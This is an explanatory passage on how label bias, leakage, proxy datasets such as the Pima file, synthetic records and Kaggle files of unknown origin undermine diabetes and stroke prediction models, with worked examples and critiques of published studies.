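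Having one disease can also affect the chance that doctors find another. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues found that people with diabetes had about ten times the odds of getting a urine test for kidney disease in any six months. They estimated that testing people without diabetes as often would have led doctors to diagnose about 55% more kidney disease in that group than a standard model predicted. The true number of missed cases is unknown, so this estimate depends on assumptions, including that the tests are never wrong and that kidney disease never improves.

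### Mislabelling a quarter of one group's cases

Researchers can measure the harm from wrong labels more directly by adding errors to good data. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) describes an experiment, first published in 2023, that did this with chest X-rays, skin images and photographs of the retina. The researchers divided the patients in each dataset into groups, such as by sex or age, giving 11 combinations of dataset and grouping. For each combination, they relabelled a random 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy. They trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals, then tested all the models against the original labels.

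The wrong labels did significant harm only when the images made it easy to tell which group a patient belonged to. Where a separate program could identify the group with an AUC below 0.9, as with sex in retinal photographs (0.64), accuracy did not fall significantly. Where the program did better, as with sex in chest X-rays (0.98 or more), accuracy fell further for the mislabelled group. Jones and Glocker explain this by splitting the prediction into parts:

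P(disease given image) = sum over groups of P(disease given image and group) × P(group given image)

If the image reveals a patient's group, the model can learn a separate pattern for each group, including the errors in that group's labels. Otherwise, the model has to use one pattern for everyone, and the correctly labelled patients outweigh the errors.

This creates a dilemma for diabetes models that include ethnicity. A group term can account for a real difference in risk, as described in the section on small groups, but it also lets the model fit a false difference caused by missed diagnoses. A developer who sees only the recorded labels cannot tell the two apart.

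The researchers in the experiment chose the mislabelled patients at random, which was unrealistic because doctors are more likely to miss mild cases. In UK Biobank, 29% of people with an HbA1c just above the threshold had no record of diabetes, compared with about 14% of those with higher values. A model trained on records therefore learns mostly from more advanced disease.

### What a model trained on diagnoses fails to find

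Jeong and colleagues measured the effect of real missed diagnoses by training two versions of the same model with the same predictors but different labels. They trained one on all participants in the training data to predict whether a person had diabetes on record, and the other only on participants without a diabetes record to predict whether a person's HbA1c was in the diabetes range. They then applied both versions to other people without a diabetes record and selected the 10% with the highest scores from each for testing. The version trained to predict recorded diabetes found 26% fewer cases than the other.

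Almost all of the difference came from non-White participants. The version trained on records found 32% of their cases and the version trained on blood results found 89%, while both found about the same share of White participants' cases. A likely reason is that the version trained on records learned to recognize diabetes by the frequent visits and many prescriptions that follow a diagnosis, a pattern that people with undiagnosed diabetes don't show. Recording was only slightly poorer for non-White people, so poorer recording can't be the main reason.

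Reaching the higher figure also took many more tests. The version trained on blood results selected 74% of non-White people without a diabetes record, and the other version selected 26%. That is roughly 4,500 tests to find 140 cases, compared with 1,600 tests to find 50. In both versions, about 3% of the non-White people selected had a high HbA1c, so the version trained on blood results found more cases mainly by testing more of the group, not by choosing more accurately within it. Testing more of the group makes sense if its members have more undiagnosed diabetes, and among people without a record, 2.6% of non-White participants had a high HbA1c, compared with 0.7% of White participants.

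Late diagnoses also distort the evaluation of prognostic models. Of the people who got their first diabetes record in the year after joining UK Biobank, 48% already had a diabetes-range HbA1c when they joined. A researcher using the records alone would count them as new cases, and would treat a model that flagged them as having predicted a disease they already had.

A single blood result can also mislabel a patient. UK Biobank retested 23 of the people with an unrecorded high HbA1c a few years later, and only 43% were still above the threshold. Doctors normally need two abnormal results to diagnose someone without symptoms, so some of the "missed" cases may not have been diabetes.

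### When HbA1c and glucose disagree

HbA1c can also be a misleading measure of a person's glucose. Glucose attaches to haemoglobin throughout the life of a red blood cell, normally about four months, so anything that shortens the cells' lives tends to lower HbA1c. G6PD deficiency, an inherited lack of an enzyme that protects red cells, has this effect. People with sickle cell trait, who carry one copy of the sickle cell gene, also tend to have a lower HbA1c than other people with the same glucose level.

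According to commonly cited estimates, sickle cell trait lowers HbA1c by about 0.3 percentage points, and a G6PD variant found mainly in people of African descent lowers it by about 0.8 points in men who carry it and 0.7 in women with two copies. Someone whose glucose would normally produce an HbA1c of 6.7% might have a result of 6.4% or even 5.9%, and would count as not having diabetes. Both variants are most common in people whose ancestors lived where malaria was widespread, so a label based only on HbA1c will miss more cases in those groups.

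Anaemia can change an HbA1c result. Iron deficiency tends to raise it, while bleeding or the early destruction of red cells tends to lower it, and the size of the effect depends on the cause and severity. A researcher could exclude people with anaemia or analyse them separately. But Jeong and colleagues found that 62% of people with low haemoglobin had no record of anaemia, so the researcher often wouldn't know whom to exclude.

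Even in people without these conditions, HbA1c and glucose tests identify quite different groups. *The Role of Hemoglobin A1C in Diabetes Screening and Diabetic Retinopathy* compared the tests in 10,416 American adults with no diabetes diagnosis. Glucose tests put 5.7% of them in the diabetes range, while HbA1c put only 1.75% there. HbA1c found about a quarter of the people the glucose tests identified.

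The choice of test can reverse which group seems to have more disease. In *Improving Detection of Prediabetes in Children and Adults*, 14.3% of Black Americans and 21.8% of White Americans had prediabetes (raised glucose below the diabetes threshold) according to a fasting glucose test and a glucose tolerance test. When HbA1c replaced the fasting test, the figures were 27.4% for Black Americans and 24.5% for White Americans. Whether a model predicts a higher risk for Black or White people would therefore depend on which tests were used to label its training data.

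Researchers disagree about why Black Americans have higher HbA1c on average. One view is that their HbA1c is higher even at the same glucose level, perhaps because of differences in red cells. Jeong and colleagues cite two studies that support this view, one of Black and White Americans and one of South Asian and White Europeans. They add that this difference may explain part of the high rate of undiagnosed diabetes among non-White people in their own data. The other view is that HbA1c correctly reflects higher average glucose, which a single fasting test can miss because glucose rises after meals. In favour of this view, some studies have found that Black Americans also have higher levels of fructosamine, a measure of glucose attached to blood proteins rather than to haemoglobin.

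A difference in average HbA1c can't by itself show whether Black patients have higher glucose or have higher HbA1c at the same glucose. *Racial/Ethnic Differences in Diabetes Screening and Hyperglycemia Among US Women* reports that, among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy but did not currently have it, HbA1c was 0.34 percentage points higher in Black and Hispanic women than in White women, after adjustment for other factors. This comparison was not between women with the same glucose, so either explanation could be right. If HbA1c is higher at the same glucose, a single threshold labels too many Black people as diabetic, but if glucose itself is higher, raising the threshold for them would leave real disease untreated. Sickle cell trait and G6PD deficiency lower HbA1c relative to glucose, so one correction for all Black patients would make the label less accurate for some of them.

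### Predicting diabetes from the tests that define it

Leakage occurs when a model uses information that would not be available at the time of the prediction or that already contains the answer. Diabetes models are especially prone to it because doctors define the disease by blood tests that researchers often also use as predictors. If the label is "HbA1c of 6.5% or more" and HbA1c is one of the predictors, the model only has to check whether that value is at least 6.5%. It will have an AUC of 1 but be useless, because a clinic that has the result can make the same check.

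Leakage can also come from later events. *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models* lists blood tests taken after the outcome as an example of a predictor to avoid. A prescription for a diabetes drug is another obvious example, and a test order is a less obvious one. Among UK Biobank participants with a high HbA1c, 99% of those whose GP had tested their HbA1c in the previous year already had a diabetes record, compared with 39% of those whose GP had not. Doctors test people with diabetes regularly, so a model could identify many diagnosed patients from the test order alone. Jeong and colleagues removed the codes for these tests from their predictors.

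HbA1c and glucose are legitimate predictors in some models, but a model that helps decide who should have a blood test can't use the result of that test. A prognostic model can use a patient's current HbA1c of 5.9% to estimate the chance of diabetes in five years, provided the researchers have excluded people who already have the disease.

Filling in missing test results can make it even harder to detect disease in people whom doctors rarely test. If a researcher gives every untested patient a typical HbA1c value, someone with undiagnosed diabetes will look healthy in both the label and the predictors.

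### An AUC of 0.978 with the tests and 0.782 without them

Kishore and Navaneethan (2026), in *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, combined 100,000 records of unknown origin, which included HbA1c and glucose, with 253,680 responses to the 2015 BRFSS, an American telephone survey without blood tests. They gave every survey respondent the same HbA1c and glucose values, the medians from the training data, and trained a model on the combined data.

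| Model | Data | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Blood tests and other predictors | File with blood tests | 0.978 |
| Survey answers only | Telephone survey | 0.782 |
| Combined, with medians filled in | Both | 0.848 |

Kishore and Navaneethan attribute the drop from 0.978 to 0.848 to imputation, the filling in of missing values. They call this the "imputation paradox" because adding records produced a worse model. A more sophisticated imputation method raised the AUC by less than 0.002, and they concluded that no method could recover the loss.

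But the three AUCs appear to come from different people. The first model was tested on people with blood results, the second on survey respondents, and the third on a mixture, 72% of whom were survey respondents. Nobody had measured the respondents' HbA1c, so imputing it could not have destroyed any information about it. If a combined model did as well on each group as the separate model tested on that group, its average AUC, weighted by group size, would be 0.837. The AUC for the whole mixture is not exactly this average, because it also depends on comparisons between people from different datasets, but 0.848 is close to the value expected if imputation had not worsened the model's performance.

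To measure how much imputation worsens predictions, the researchers would need to compare the combined model with each separate model on the same people. If the combined model did worse than the first model for people with blood results, adding the survey records would have done harm.

The drop mostly shows how much easier it is to identify diabetes with the diagnostic tests than without them. Kishore and Navaneethan acknowledge that, with both tests available, prediction closely resembles diagnosis. They describe their method as "leakage-free" because they calculated the medians and other settings from the training data alone. This keeps information about patients in the test set out of training, but it doesn't remove predictors that define the disease. For a clinic deciding whom to test, 0.782 is the relevant figure.

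To avoid the supposed drawback, they propose sending patients with both blood results to the first model and everyone else to the combined one. They report an AUC of 0.8496 for this, but their printed formula gives 0.885. Neither figure is reliable, because the formula uses the combined model's AUC for the whole mixture as if it applied to survey respondents alone. A patient with both results would also have little need for a model, since a doctor could compare the results with the diagnostic thresholds.

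The combined model's predicted risks were also too high. Only 34% of the people with a predicted risk of 50% or more had diabetes, compared with the more than half expected from a well-calibrated model. The researchers had added artificial diabetes cases until they made up half of the training data, which pushes predicted risks up.

The study's largest practical claim also depends on how it labeled people. Kishore and Navaneethan estimate that lowering the threshold from 50% to 30% would identify about 16,600 more people with diabetes per million screened, and they describe these as patients who would otherwise go undiagnosed. But in the survey data, which supplied most of the test records, people counted as positive only if they reported diagnosed or borderline diabetes. Most of the additional patients had therefore probably already heard about their condition from a doctor. Survey respondents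 with undiagnosed diabetes counted as healthy, so when the model correctly flagged one of them, the study counted a false positive.

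## Why public datasets stand in for clinical records

A proxy dataset is one that developers use in place of records from the patients the model is meant for. The telephone survey in the last example was a proxy, since clinics don't collect their patients' data by telephone survey. Developers often use proxies because the real records are hard to get, or because they only want to try out an algorithm.

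### What makes a proxy attractive

Privacy laws and hospital rules limit who may see patients' records. *Graph neural networks for networked analysis of gestational diabetes risk factors* describes a model of diabetes in pregnancy. The researchers could not release their own clinical data, so the public part of their work uses the Pima Indians Diabetes Database, a small dataset that anyone can download. They acknowledge that the women in this dataset are not a gestational diabetes cohort.

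Researchers who qualify for access may still have to wait. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) lists the access rules for 36 health datasets. Ten require an application, and several others require registration, credentials or an institutional licence. Anyone can immediately download NHANES, the American examination survey.

Sometimes the available records lack the predictors a model needs. Majyambere, Lindgren and colleagues (2026), in *Early Type 2 diabetes risk prediction using explainable machine learning*, wanted to help community health workers in Rwanda find people with diabetes by asking about symptoms such as thirst. Their Rwandan modelling data included measurements such as waist size and blood pressure but no symptoms, so they trained the symptom model on a public dataset of 520 people.

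Researchers with a new algorithm also need to compare it with older ones on the same data. According to *CopulaSMOTE* (2025), hundreds of comparative studies have used the Pima file. Teachers like it too, because it fits in one small table. *Diabetes Prediction and Management Using Machine Learning Approaches* (2025) recommends it as a classic of machine learning tutorials, but wrongly says its last column shows whether a pregnancy has occurred, when it actually shows whether the woman tested positive for diabetes.

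### Mass-produced papers from NHANES

A public dataset also lets researchers publish quickly. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) found 341 papers from the past decade that used NHANES to link a single predictor to a health condition (*Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*). Journals published an average of 4 such papers a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

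Free software can download NHANES data straight into an analysis program. Suchak and colleagues suspect that AI tools now speed up the rest of the work, and that paper mills, which sell manuscripts to clients, are taking advantage. Their evidence is the number of papers and how similar they are, which can't show who wrote any particular paper.

Many of the reported links may be false. NHANES has hundreds of variables, and anyone who tests enough pairs will find some that seem related by chance. Depression was the most studied condition, with 28 papers, each reporting a statistically significant link to a different factor, or to the same factor measured differently. Only 13 of these links remained significant after Suchak and colleagues corrected for 28 tests. Researchers probably ran many more tests than that, since they seldom publish the ones that find no link.

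Some papers also used only part of the data. Two studied the link between the same inflammation index and diabetes. One used data from 2003–2018 and the other from 2017–2020, although data were available for 1999–2020. A researcher who chooses the years after seeing the results can pick those with the strongest link. These papers report associations, not prediction models, but a developer who chose predictors from them would probably include some that don't work.

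Spick and colleagues found similar growth in the number of papers using nine health datasets, including NHANES. There were 23,005 such papers in 2025, about twice as many as expected from the earlier trend, though this count doesn't distinguish good work from bad. The researchers partly blame permissive access for the growth. But five of the nine datasets, including UK Biobank, require an application, credentials or a licence for data on individuals (two of the five also publish genetic summaries openly), so access rules alone evidently don't prevent mass production of papers.

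The case for keeping such data open is strong. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* notes that NHANES is free to people in every country and has been the source of many important studies. Without it, researchers would know much less about undiagnosed diabetes in the United States or how much Americans understate their weight. Outsiders can also rerun an analysis of open data, which they can rarely do with hospital records.

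In *More science friction for less science fiction*, Byrne and Stender (2025) note reports that similar manuscripts have overwhelmed some journals. Spick and colleagues write that publishers are now discouraging submissions that use open health datasets. That would also discourage careful researchers, including those who have no other data.

### Three diabetes files and the people in them

*From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules* (2026) tests one method on three public diabetes files, among others. The files cover very different people and outcomes:

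| File | People | Predictors | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pima | 768 women of Pima heritage, aged 21 or over, living near Phoenix, Arizona | Pregnancies, glucose two hours into a glucose tolerance test, blood pressure, skinfold thickness, insulin, BMI, family history score, age | Diabetes by a glucose test or found in routine care (268 women, 35%) |
| 2015 BRFSS extract | 253,680 adults who answered an American telephone survey | 21 answers about health, habits and circumstances | Own report of diabetes or borderline diabetes (14%) |
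| 130 US hospitals | Inpatients with diabetes, over a decade | Facts about the hospital stay, such as diagnoses and drugs | Return to hospital |

Everyone in the hospital file already has diabetes. A model trained on this file may help a hospital plan follow-up care, but it can't learn to tell people with diabetes from people without it.

The BRFSS extract has the opposite problem, because most people in it report no diabetes. Majyambere and colleagues cite a model trained on it that was 86.6% accurate but identified only 17% of the people with diabetes. Predicting no diabetes for everyone would be about 86% accurate.

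The label in the Pima file is easy to misunderstand. According to the file's documentation (Sigillito, *Pima Indians Diabetes Database*), a woman was labeled positive if her two-hour glucose reached 200 mg/dL at any survey examination, or if doctors found diabetes during routine care. The researchers who first used the file wanted to forecast diabetes within five years, so their model was prognostic. But Yildirim (2022) describes the task in a later copy of the file, *Pima-Indians-Diabetes-Dataset*, as predicting whether a patient *has* diabetes. In a diagnostic model, using two-hour glucose as a predictor would be leakage, because the label is partly defined by that measurement.

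### Zeros and missing weights

Some women in the Pima file have a blood pressure or BMI of zero, which is impossible in a living person, yet the documentation states that the file has no missing values. mlbench's *PimaIndiansDiabetes* (2026), the manual page for a copy in a statistics package, describes a corrected version that treats zeros as missing for glucose, blood pressure, skinfold thickness, insulin and BMI. Zero pregnancies is a real value, so a researcher can't delete every zero.

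A model that treats the zeros as real measurements can make large errors. The average BMI in the file is 32. If each unit of BMI adds 0.10 to the log odds of diabetes, recording a woman's BMI as 0 instead of 32 lowers her predicted log odds by 3.2, which divides her predicted odds by about 25. The false zeros also distort the coefficients, because the software fits the model as if these women were very thin.

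The BRFSS extract has lost something else. The full survey gives each respondent a weight, roughly the number of American adults that person represents, to correct for groups that are more likely to answer. The extract leaves the weights out. Suppose 60% of respondents are 55 or over, compared with 40% of all adults, and diabetes affects 20% of older people and 6% of younger ones:

- Share with diabetes among respondents: 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 6% = 14.4%.
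- Share with diabetes among all adults: 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 6% = 11.6%.

A model that includes age might still predict well for each age group, but its average predicted risk, AUC and PPV would reflect the respondents. The extract also omits ethnicity, so developers can't use it to check whether a model works equally well for different ethnic groups.

### How the Pima data became a benchmark

The people researchers called Pima call themselves Akimel O'odham, or River People. Radin's *Digital Natives* (2017) traces how their medical records became a standard test for algorithms.

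The Pima farmed along the Gila River in Arizona for centuries. In the 1870s and 1880s, settlers built dams and diversions upstream that cut off the Pima's water. Famine followed, and the US government supplied canned and processed food. An anthropologist in the early twentieth century reported only one case of diabetes among the Pima. By 1990, their reservation had the highest recorded rate of type 2 diabetes of any geographically defined population. Members of the community blame the loss of farming and the change of diet, while some researchers have emphasised genes.

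The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) came across the high rate in 1963 during a survey of arthritis. From 1965, it asked every resident aged five or over to have an examination about every two years. It planned to do this for ten years but continued for more than forty.

In 1988, researchers from the NIH and Johns Hopkins University used some of these records to test ADAP, an early neural network. They said they chose this population partly because the reservation made it easy to identify. They trained ADAP on records from 576 women and tested it on the other 192, where its sensitivity and specificity were both 76%. Two years later, Vincent Sigillito of Johns Hopkins donated the file to an online repository that David Aha and other graduate students had started at the University of California, Irvine.

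Aha told Radin that the file was popular because its topic seemed important and its table was small and simple. Even the missing values helped, because they made the data resemble real problems. By March 2017, the file's page had nearly 260,000 views. Researchers had also used the file to refine algorithms with no connection to medicine, including some that predict fires under New York's manhole covers.

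People who joined a diabetes study in 1965 could not have agreed to this use, since the repository did not exist until 1987. At the time, concern about reuse was mostly about crediting researchers. For example, the researchers who donated a heart disease file wanted users to cite them, and considered the patients protected because the data were anonymous.

Anonymity doesn't give a community any say over what others do with its data. In 2000 the community's lieutenant governor, Richard Narcia, told Congress that it had lost "direct control" over the treatment of serious diseases affecting its people. A health research ordinance that the community passed in 2009 requires researchers who want to work there to explain who will own the data and what control the participants and the community will have over later use. Radin, who asked for interviews in 2015 and got no reply, argues that others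 should respect this as a refusal.

The ordinance can do little about copies that already exist. According to mlbench, the Irvine repository no longer seems to offer the file, but mlbench still does. Yildirim's altered copy is labeled public domain, although Yildirim did not collect the data and was not from the institute that did.

The original study advanced medicine. William Knowler, an NIH researcher who worked on it, told Congress that it had contributed much to the world's understanding of type 2 diabetes. The participants gained less from it. They received medical care and, by the 1990s, $50 for each round of tests, but the NIH did not fund a large prevention programme involving them until 1996, and obesity and diabetes in the community had not noticeably declined by the turn of the century.

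The Akimel O'odham are greatly over-represented in machine learning benchmarks, but better care was slow to reach them. The review by Pham and colleagues found that American Indians are scarce in other diabetes training data.

### Moving a model to people with less diabetes

A model trained on the Pima file learns from a group in which 35% have diabetes, while the share in most clinics is much lower. Rogers, McCall and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging AI to improve disease screening among American Indians*, criticise researchers who overlook this. They give the example of a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, used on 1,000 people:

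- If 40% have the disease, the test flags 360 of the 400 sick people and 120 of the 600 healthy ones. The PPV is 360 / 480, or 75%.
- If 10% have it, the test flags 90 of the 100 sick people and 180 of the 900 healthy ones. The PPV is 90 / 270, or 33%.

The predicted risks also need correcting. If sick people have the same mix of predictor values in both populations, and so do healthy people, then

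correct odds = predicted odds × (odds of disease in the new population / odds of disease in the training data)

The odds of disease are 268 / 500, or 0.54, in the Pima file and 0.11 in a population where 10% have diabetes. A predicted risk of 50% means odds of 1, which the formula reduces to about 0.21, or a risk of 17%. The assumption is doubtful, because healthy women on one reservation may differ a lot from healthy people elsewhere in weight, age and glucose.

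Rogers and colleagues also ran an experiment on 2,468 participants in the Strong Heart Study, which follows American Indians from 12 tribes. They trained three types of model to identify three conditions. The results for logistic regression were:

| | Hypertension | Diabetes | Peripheral artery disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with the condition | 38% | 26% | 4% |
| Sensitivity | 65% | 45% | 2% |
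| Specificity | 88% | 92% | 99% |
| PPV | 76% | 63% | 18% |

According to the paper's abstract, sensitivity stayed high as the conditions became rarer, but in the results table it falls almost to zero. Rogers and colleagues wrongly attribute the fall to an increase in false positives. False positives don't affect sensitivity, and the rise in specificity means there were fewer of them.

The threshold is a more likely cause. Software usually flags people whose predicted risk is above 50%, and few people reach that level when a condition affects 4% of the group. One of the other models, a random forest, found no cases of artery disease and still had an accuracy of 96%. A lower threshold would have found more cases.

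The experiment compared three diseases in the same people, so it didn't test what happens when a model is used on a new population. Artery disease may be harder to predict from the available data. The example with 1,000 people is still correct, because it follows from the definition of PPV.

The change in prevalence would be bigger for the Rwandan symptom model. In the public file, 62% of people had diabetes, compared with 2.2% who counted as cases in the health workers' records. The published test results correspond to the model flagging 62 of 66 people with diabetes and 1 of 38 people without it, which gives a PPV of 98%. With the same sensitivity and specificity at 2.2% prevalence, the PPV would be about 45%. That estimate depends on a single false alarm, and a second one among the 38 would have reduced it to about 29%. False alarms would do fairly little harm, however, because the plan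 is to check people's measurements with a second model before doing a blood test.

Testing a model on another public dataset doesn't show whether it will work in a clinic. *Generalizable Diabetes Risk Stratification via Hybrid Machine Learning Models* (2025) uses 100,000 records from Kaggle, a dataset-sharing website, and the Pima file for external validation. The Pima file covers women examined on one reservation decades ago, so a good result on it would be weak evidence of how well a model would work for patients at a clinic today.

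### Synthetic records

Some developers avoid the privacy problem by using synthetic records, which software generates to resemble real ones. Patients don't have to provide any new data, and researchers may not need ethical approval.

One common method, SMOTE, creates artificial patient records by blending the values of similar real ones. Developers mostly use it to add cases when a disease is rare in their data. *CopulaSMOTE* notes that most studies don't check whether the new records have plausible combinations of values. Blending also can't supply information about a group that the original data left out.

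Artificial patients can make a model look better than it is if they get into the test data. Majyambere and colleagues describe an Iranian study of 3,203 people, 402 of them with diabetes, that reported an AUC of 0.993. The researchers had applied SMOTE to the whole dataset, so an artificial patient in the test set could be a blend of real patients in the training set. The model would then already have been trained on very similar patients.

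Language models can write whole patient records from a short instruction. In *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) had seven models write 140,000 records covering 20 diseases, then compared the patients' sex and race with real US figures. One version of Llama 2 made 96% of its patients with hypertension male, although the real share is 52%. Qwen-14B made 97% of its patients with multiple sclerosis female, compared with 76% in reality.

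Errors in race were less predictable. In the records Yi-34B generated, 77% of patients with hypertension were Black, while the real share is about 15%. Across all models and diseases, the share of Hispanic patients was on average 12 percentage points too low. Larger models generated more complete records but tended to exaggerate sex differences more, although this trend was not statistically significant.

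Diabetes was not among the 20 diseases, and the models are now several generations old, so newer ones may do better or worse. A developer could also fix the proportions by specifying each patient's sex and race in the instruction, but that would not make the rest of the record accurate. Huang and colleagues checked whether records were complete and whom they described, but not whether measurements such as weight and blood pressure were related as they are in real patients. A prediction model trained on such records would learn whatever relationships the language model had produced.

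### Comparing algorithms and estimating risk

A proxy dataset is good enough for checking that code runs, and it lets researchers compare algorithms on identical data, but these comparisons can mislead. Published AUCs on the Pima dataset range from 0.75 to 0.87, and *CopulaSMOTE* attributes most of the spread to how researchers prepared and resampled the data rather than to their choice of algorithm.

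Decades after ADAP reached 76% accuracy, *Training multi-layer spiking neural networks with plastic synaptic weights and delays* reports a test accuracy of about 77% for a much newer kind of network. With 192 women in a test set, an accuracy of 76% is typically off by about 3 percentage points by chance, so a one-point gain may be due to chance alone. According to Radin, critics in the 1990s were already complaining that the Irvine repository encouraged dull papers about such small improvements.

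Much higher scores on the same file deserve suspicion. *Machine learning and deep learning predictive models for type 2 diabetes* (Fregoso-Aparicio, Noguez and colleagues, 2021) cites one model with an accuracy of 97% and another with a sensitivity of 100%. It credits the file with being clean and well organised, which is hard to reconcile with the file's impossible zeros. A model can also reach 100% sensitivity by flagging every patient as diabetic.

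To find out whether a model's predicted risks are right for a clinic's patients, researchers have to test it on similar people. Such tests are rare, and *Machine learning-based risk prediction models for type 2 diabetes in primary care* found only one study that had tested existing models in an independent primary care population. The Pima file can't replace such a test, however good the algorithm, because it contains no men and one of its eight predictors is the number of pregnancies.

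## Diabetes and stroke models built on data of unknown origin

Researchers know who is in the Pima file, who examined the women and why, but they know none of this about two popular health files on Kaggle, Google's dataset-sharing website. Anyone can upload a file to Kaggle, which hosts over 550,000 datasets, according to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*.

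Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student at the Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Australia, came across Kaggle while looking for data for his thesis on prediction models. He tried to find out where its health datasets came from but found no information. He and three colleagues examined two of the datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes, and traced how other researchers had used them. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) conclude that nobody should use either dataset to inform research or medical practice.

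### Nine questions about provenance

The researchers picked these files because they were large, public and widely used in peer-reviewed papers, but lacked clear provenance (a record of who collected the data, from whom, when, where, how and why). The study can therefore show how far undocumented data can spread, but not how common such data are on Kaggle.

The stroke file has 5,110 rows. Each row lists a person's sex, age, marital status, type of work, type of residence, smoking status, BMI and average glucose, and whether the person has hypertension or heart disease or has had a stroke. About 5% of the rows record a stroke. The diabetes file includes BMI, HbA1c and blood glucose, as do the 100,000 records that Kishore and Navaneethan used in their imputation study.

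Gibson and colleagues checked both files against nine items from TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for reporting prediction models. The items include the source of the data, the collection dates, the setting, any quality checks, the outcome and the handling of missing values, according to *If You Cannot Trace The Data, Do Not Trust The Model*, a Code & Cure podcast episode about the study. Both files scored zero out of nine (QUT, 2026). They have outcome columns, but a heading such as "stroke" doesn't show who made the diagnosis or how.

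### Signs that the data may not be real

Someone could upload real records without describing them, so a score of zero doesn't prove that data are fake. But the numbers in these files also look odd.

The files contain thousands of duplicated patient records, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*. Some repetition is normal in a large file with few columns, because two people can happen to have the same age, sex, BMI and so on. If every combination of values is equally likely, the number of matching pairs to expect by chance is

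expected matching pairs = n(n − 1) / (2K)

where n is the number of people and K is the number of possible combinations. For 100,000 people and 10 million combinations, that is about 500 pairs. Real values cluster, so the true number would be higher. Thousands of duplicates are a good reason for suspicion, but they don't settle the matter alone.

The files also have very few missing values. In real clinics, staff don't weigh or measure everyone, and the podcast's hosts, an emergency doctor and an AI researcher, doubted that tens of thousands of real records could be so complete. One of them pointed out that somebody might have handled the gaps without saying how. If that person deleted incomplete records, some groups may have lost more people than others, as happened with the filters that Acitores Cortina and colleagues tested.

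In the diabetes file, HbA1c and blood glucose are also only weakly related to each other, and BMI is only weakly related to both. Across the whole range, people with a high HbA1c should tend to have high glucose as well, even though the two tests often disagree about who is just over the diagnostic threshold. Making up each column separately would produce weak relationships like these, and so would shuffling the columns of a real dataset to hide patients' identities. Either way, a model would learn relationships that don't exist in patients.

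Gibson's colleague Adrian Barnett, a statistician at QUT, and the rest of the team suspect that someone may have fabricated the data, according to a *Nature* report quoted in Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup* (2026). In their published abstract, they conclude only that they could not verify the data as authentic.

### From the files to clinics and calculators

The team then searched for papers that had used either file to build a prediction model. They reported 124 in the version of the study they posted in February 2026 and 125 in the final version in June, with first authors from 32 countries.

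| What the researchers found | Number |
|---|---|
| Studies that built a model from either file | 125 |
| Review articles that cite the models | 86 |
| Models with evidence of use in clinical practice | 3 |
| Other models that developers turned into a computer or phone tool | 11 |
| Models cited in a medical device patent | 1 |
| Studies cited in policy documents | 0 |

Two of the 11 tools, both stroke risk calculators, were still online in June. The patent belongs to the California Institute of Technology and the University of Southern California. Of the stroke papers, 67% included practical recommendations, as did 80% of the diabetes papers. Most of the papers had no ethics statement.

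There is little evidence of clinical use. Retraction Watch describes three cases, probably the same three as in the table. According to one paper, a hospital in Indonesia would use the model. According to another, the model was being deployed in a local heart clinic, and according to a third, the model had successfully diagnosed a stroke. All three statements come from the developers. It is unknown how many patients received a score or what doctors did with it.

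Nobody has publicly identified a patient harmed by one of these models. This is weak evidence that the models are safe, because if a falsely low score led a doctor to skip a test, the result would look like any other missed diagnosis. Gibson and colleagues warn that some patients could miss treatment they need, while others could be treated unnecessarily.

Even if the data are fake, the models may still have some use. Anyone who invented a stroke dataset would presumably give more strokes to older people, so a model trained on it would correctly rank an 80-year-old at higher risk than a 30-year-old. But the size of the predicted risks would depend on the dataset's stroke rate, which nobody can connect to a real population or period.

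### How the stroke file acquired a history

Several papers name a source for the stroke data, but their accounts differ. Two mention clinics in Bangladesh. Others credit clinical volunteers, electronic health records from the consulting firm McKinsey & Company, or "prestigious healthcare organizations" such as the WHO. Barnett says most of these authors are "clearly lying", because their accounts conflict. Some may have repeated a false account in good faith, but at most one of the accounts is likely to be right. Another paper acknowledges that the data had no known origin but makes clinical recommendations anyway.

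Researchers' descriptions can also make the file seem more credible. *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models* calls it "a retrospective cohort", a term for a group of real people studied through their past records. The paper uses the file only to illustrate a statistical problem, and invented patients might be adequate for that purpose. But a reader who first saw the file there would have no reason to doubt it.

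In January 2026 a file with the same fields appeared on Mendeley Data, another repository, under the title *Clinical Stroke Risk Prediction Dataset* (2026). It has a DOI, a permanent identifier of the kind journals give to papers, so researchers can cite it like a publication. Barnett sees "a kind of laundering effect" in the 86 review articles, because few people check the data once a model appears in a meta-analysis.

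### Why nobody can tell whom the files represent

The stroke file doesn't record ethnicity, so nobody can calculate a representation ratio for any ethnic group in it. *Comprehensive Diabetes Clinical Dataset(100k Rows)*, also from Kaggle, does list each person's race and location. A developer could compare its racial mix with census figures, but if somebody had generated the rows, a close match would only show which proportions that person chose. Checking the model's accuracy by race would have a similar problem, because the model would look fair if the same invented rule decided who had diabetes in every group.

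Even if all the rows describe real people, a researcher who doesn't know where the data came from can't work out who is missing. The predicted risks could be too high if the rows came from a hospital and too low if they came from volunteers. The researcher also can't judge label bias without knowing whether "diabetes" means a blood test result, a diagnosis code or the person's own answer to a question.

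The order of events is also unclear. *A multi-modal data fusion and real-time monitoring on stroke risk prediction* uses the stroke file to predict who will have a stroke, but describes the outcome as whether the patient has had one. If doctors discovered some patients' hypertension while treating their strokes, the hypertension records would partly result from the outcome, and using them as a predictor would be leakage.

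### Why a random split cannot reveal the problem

Most developers test a model on data held back from training, such as a random 20% of the rows. This shows whether the model has memorised its training data, but not whether the data are real.

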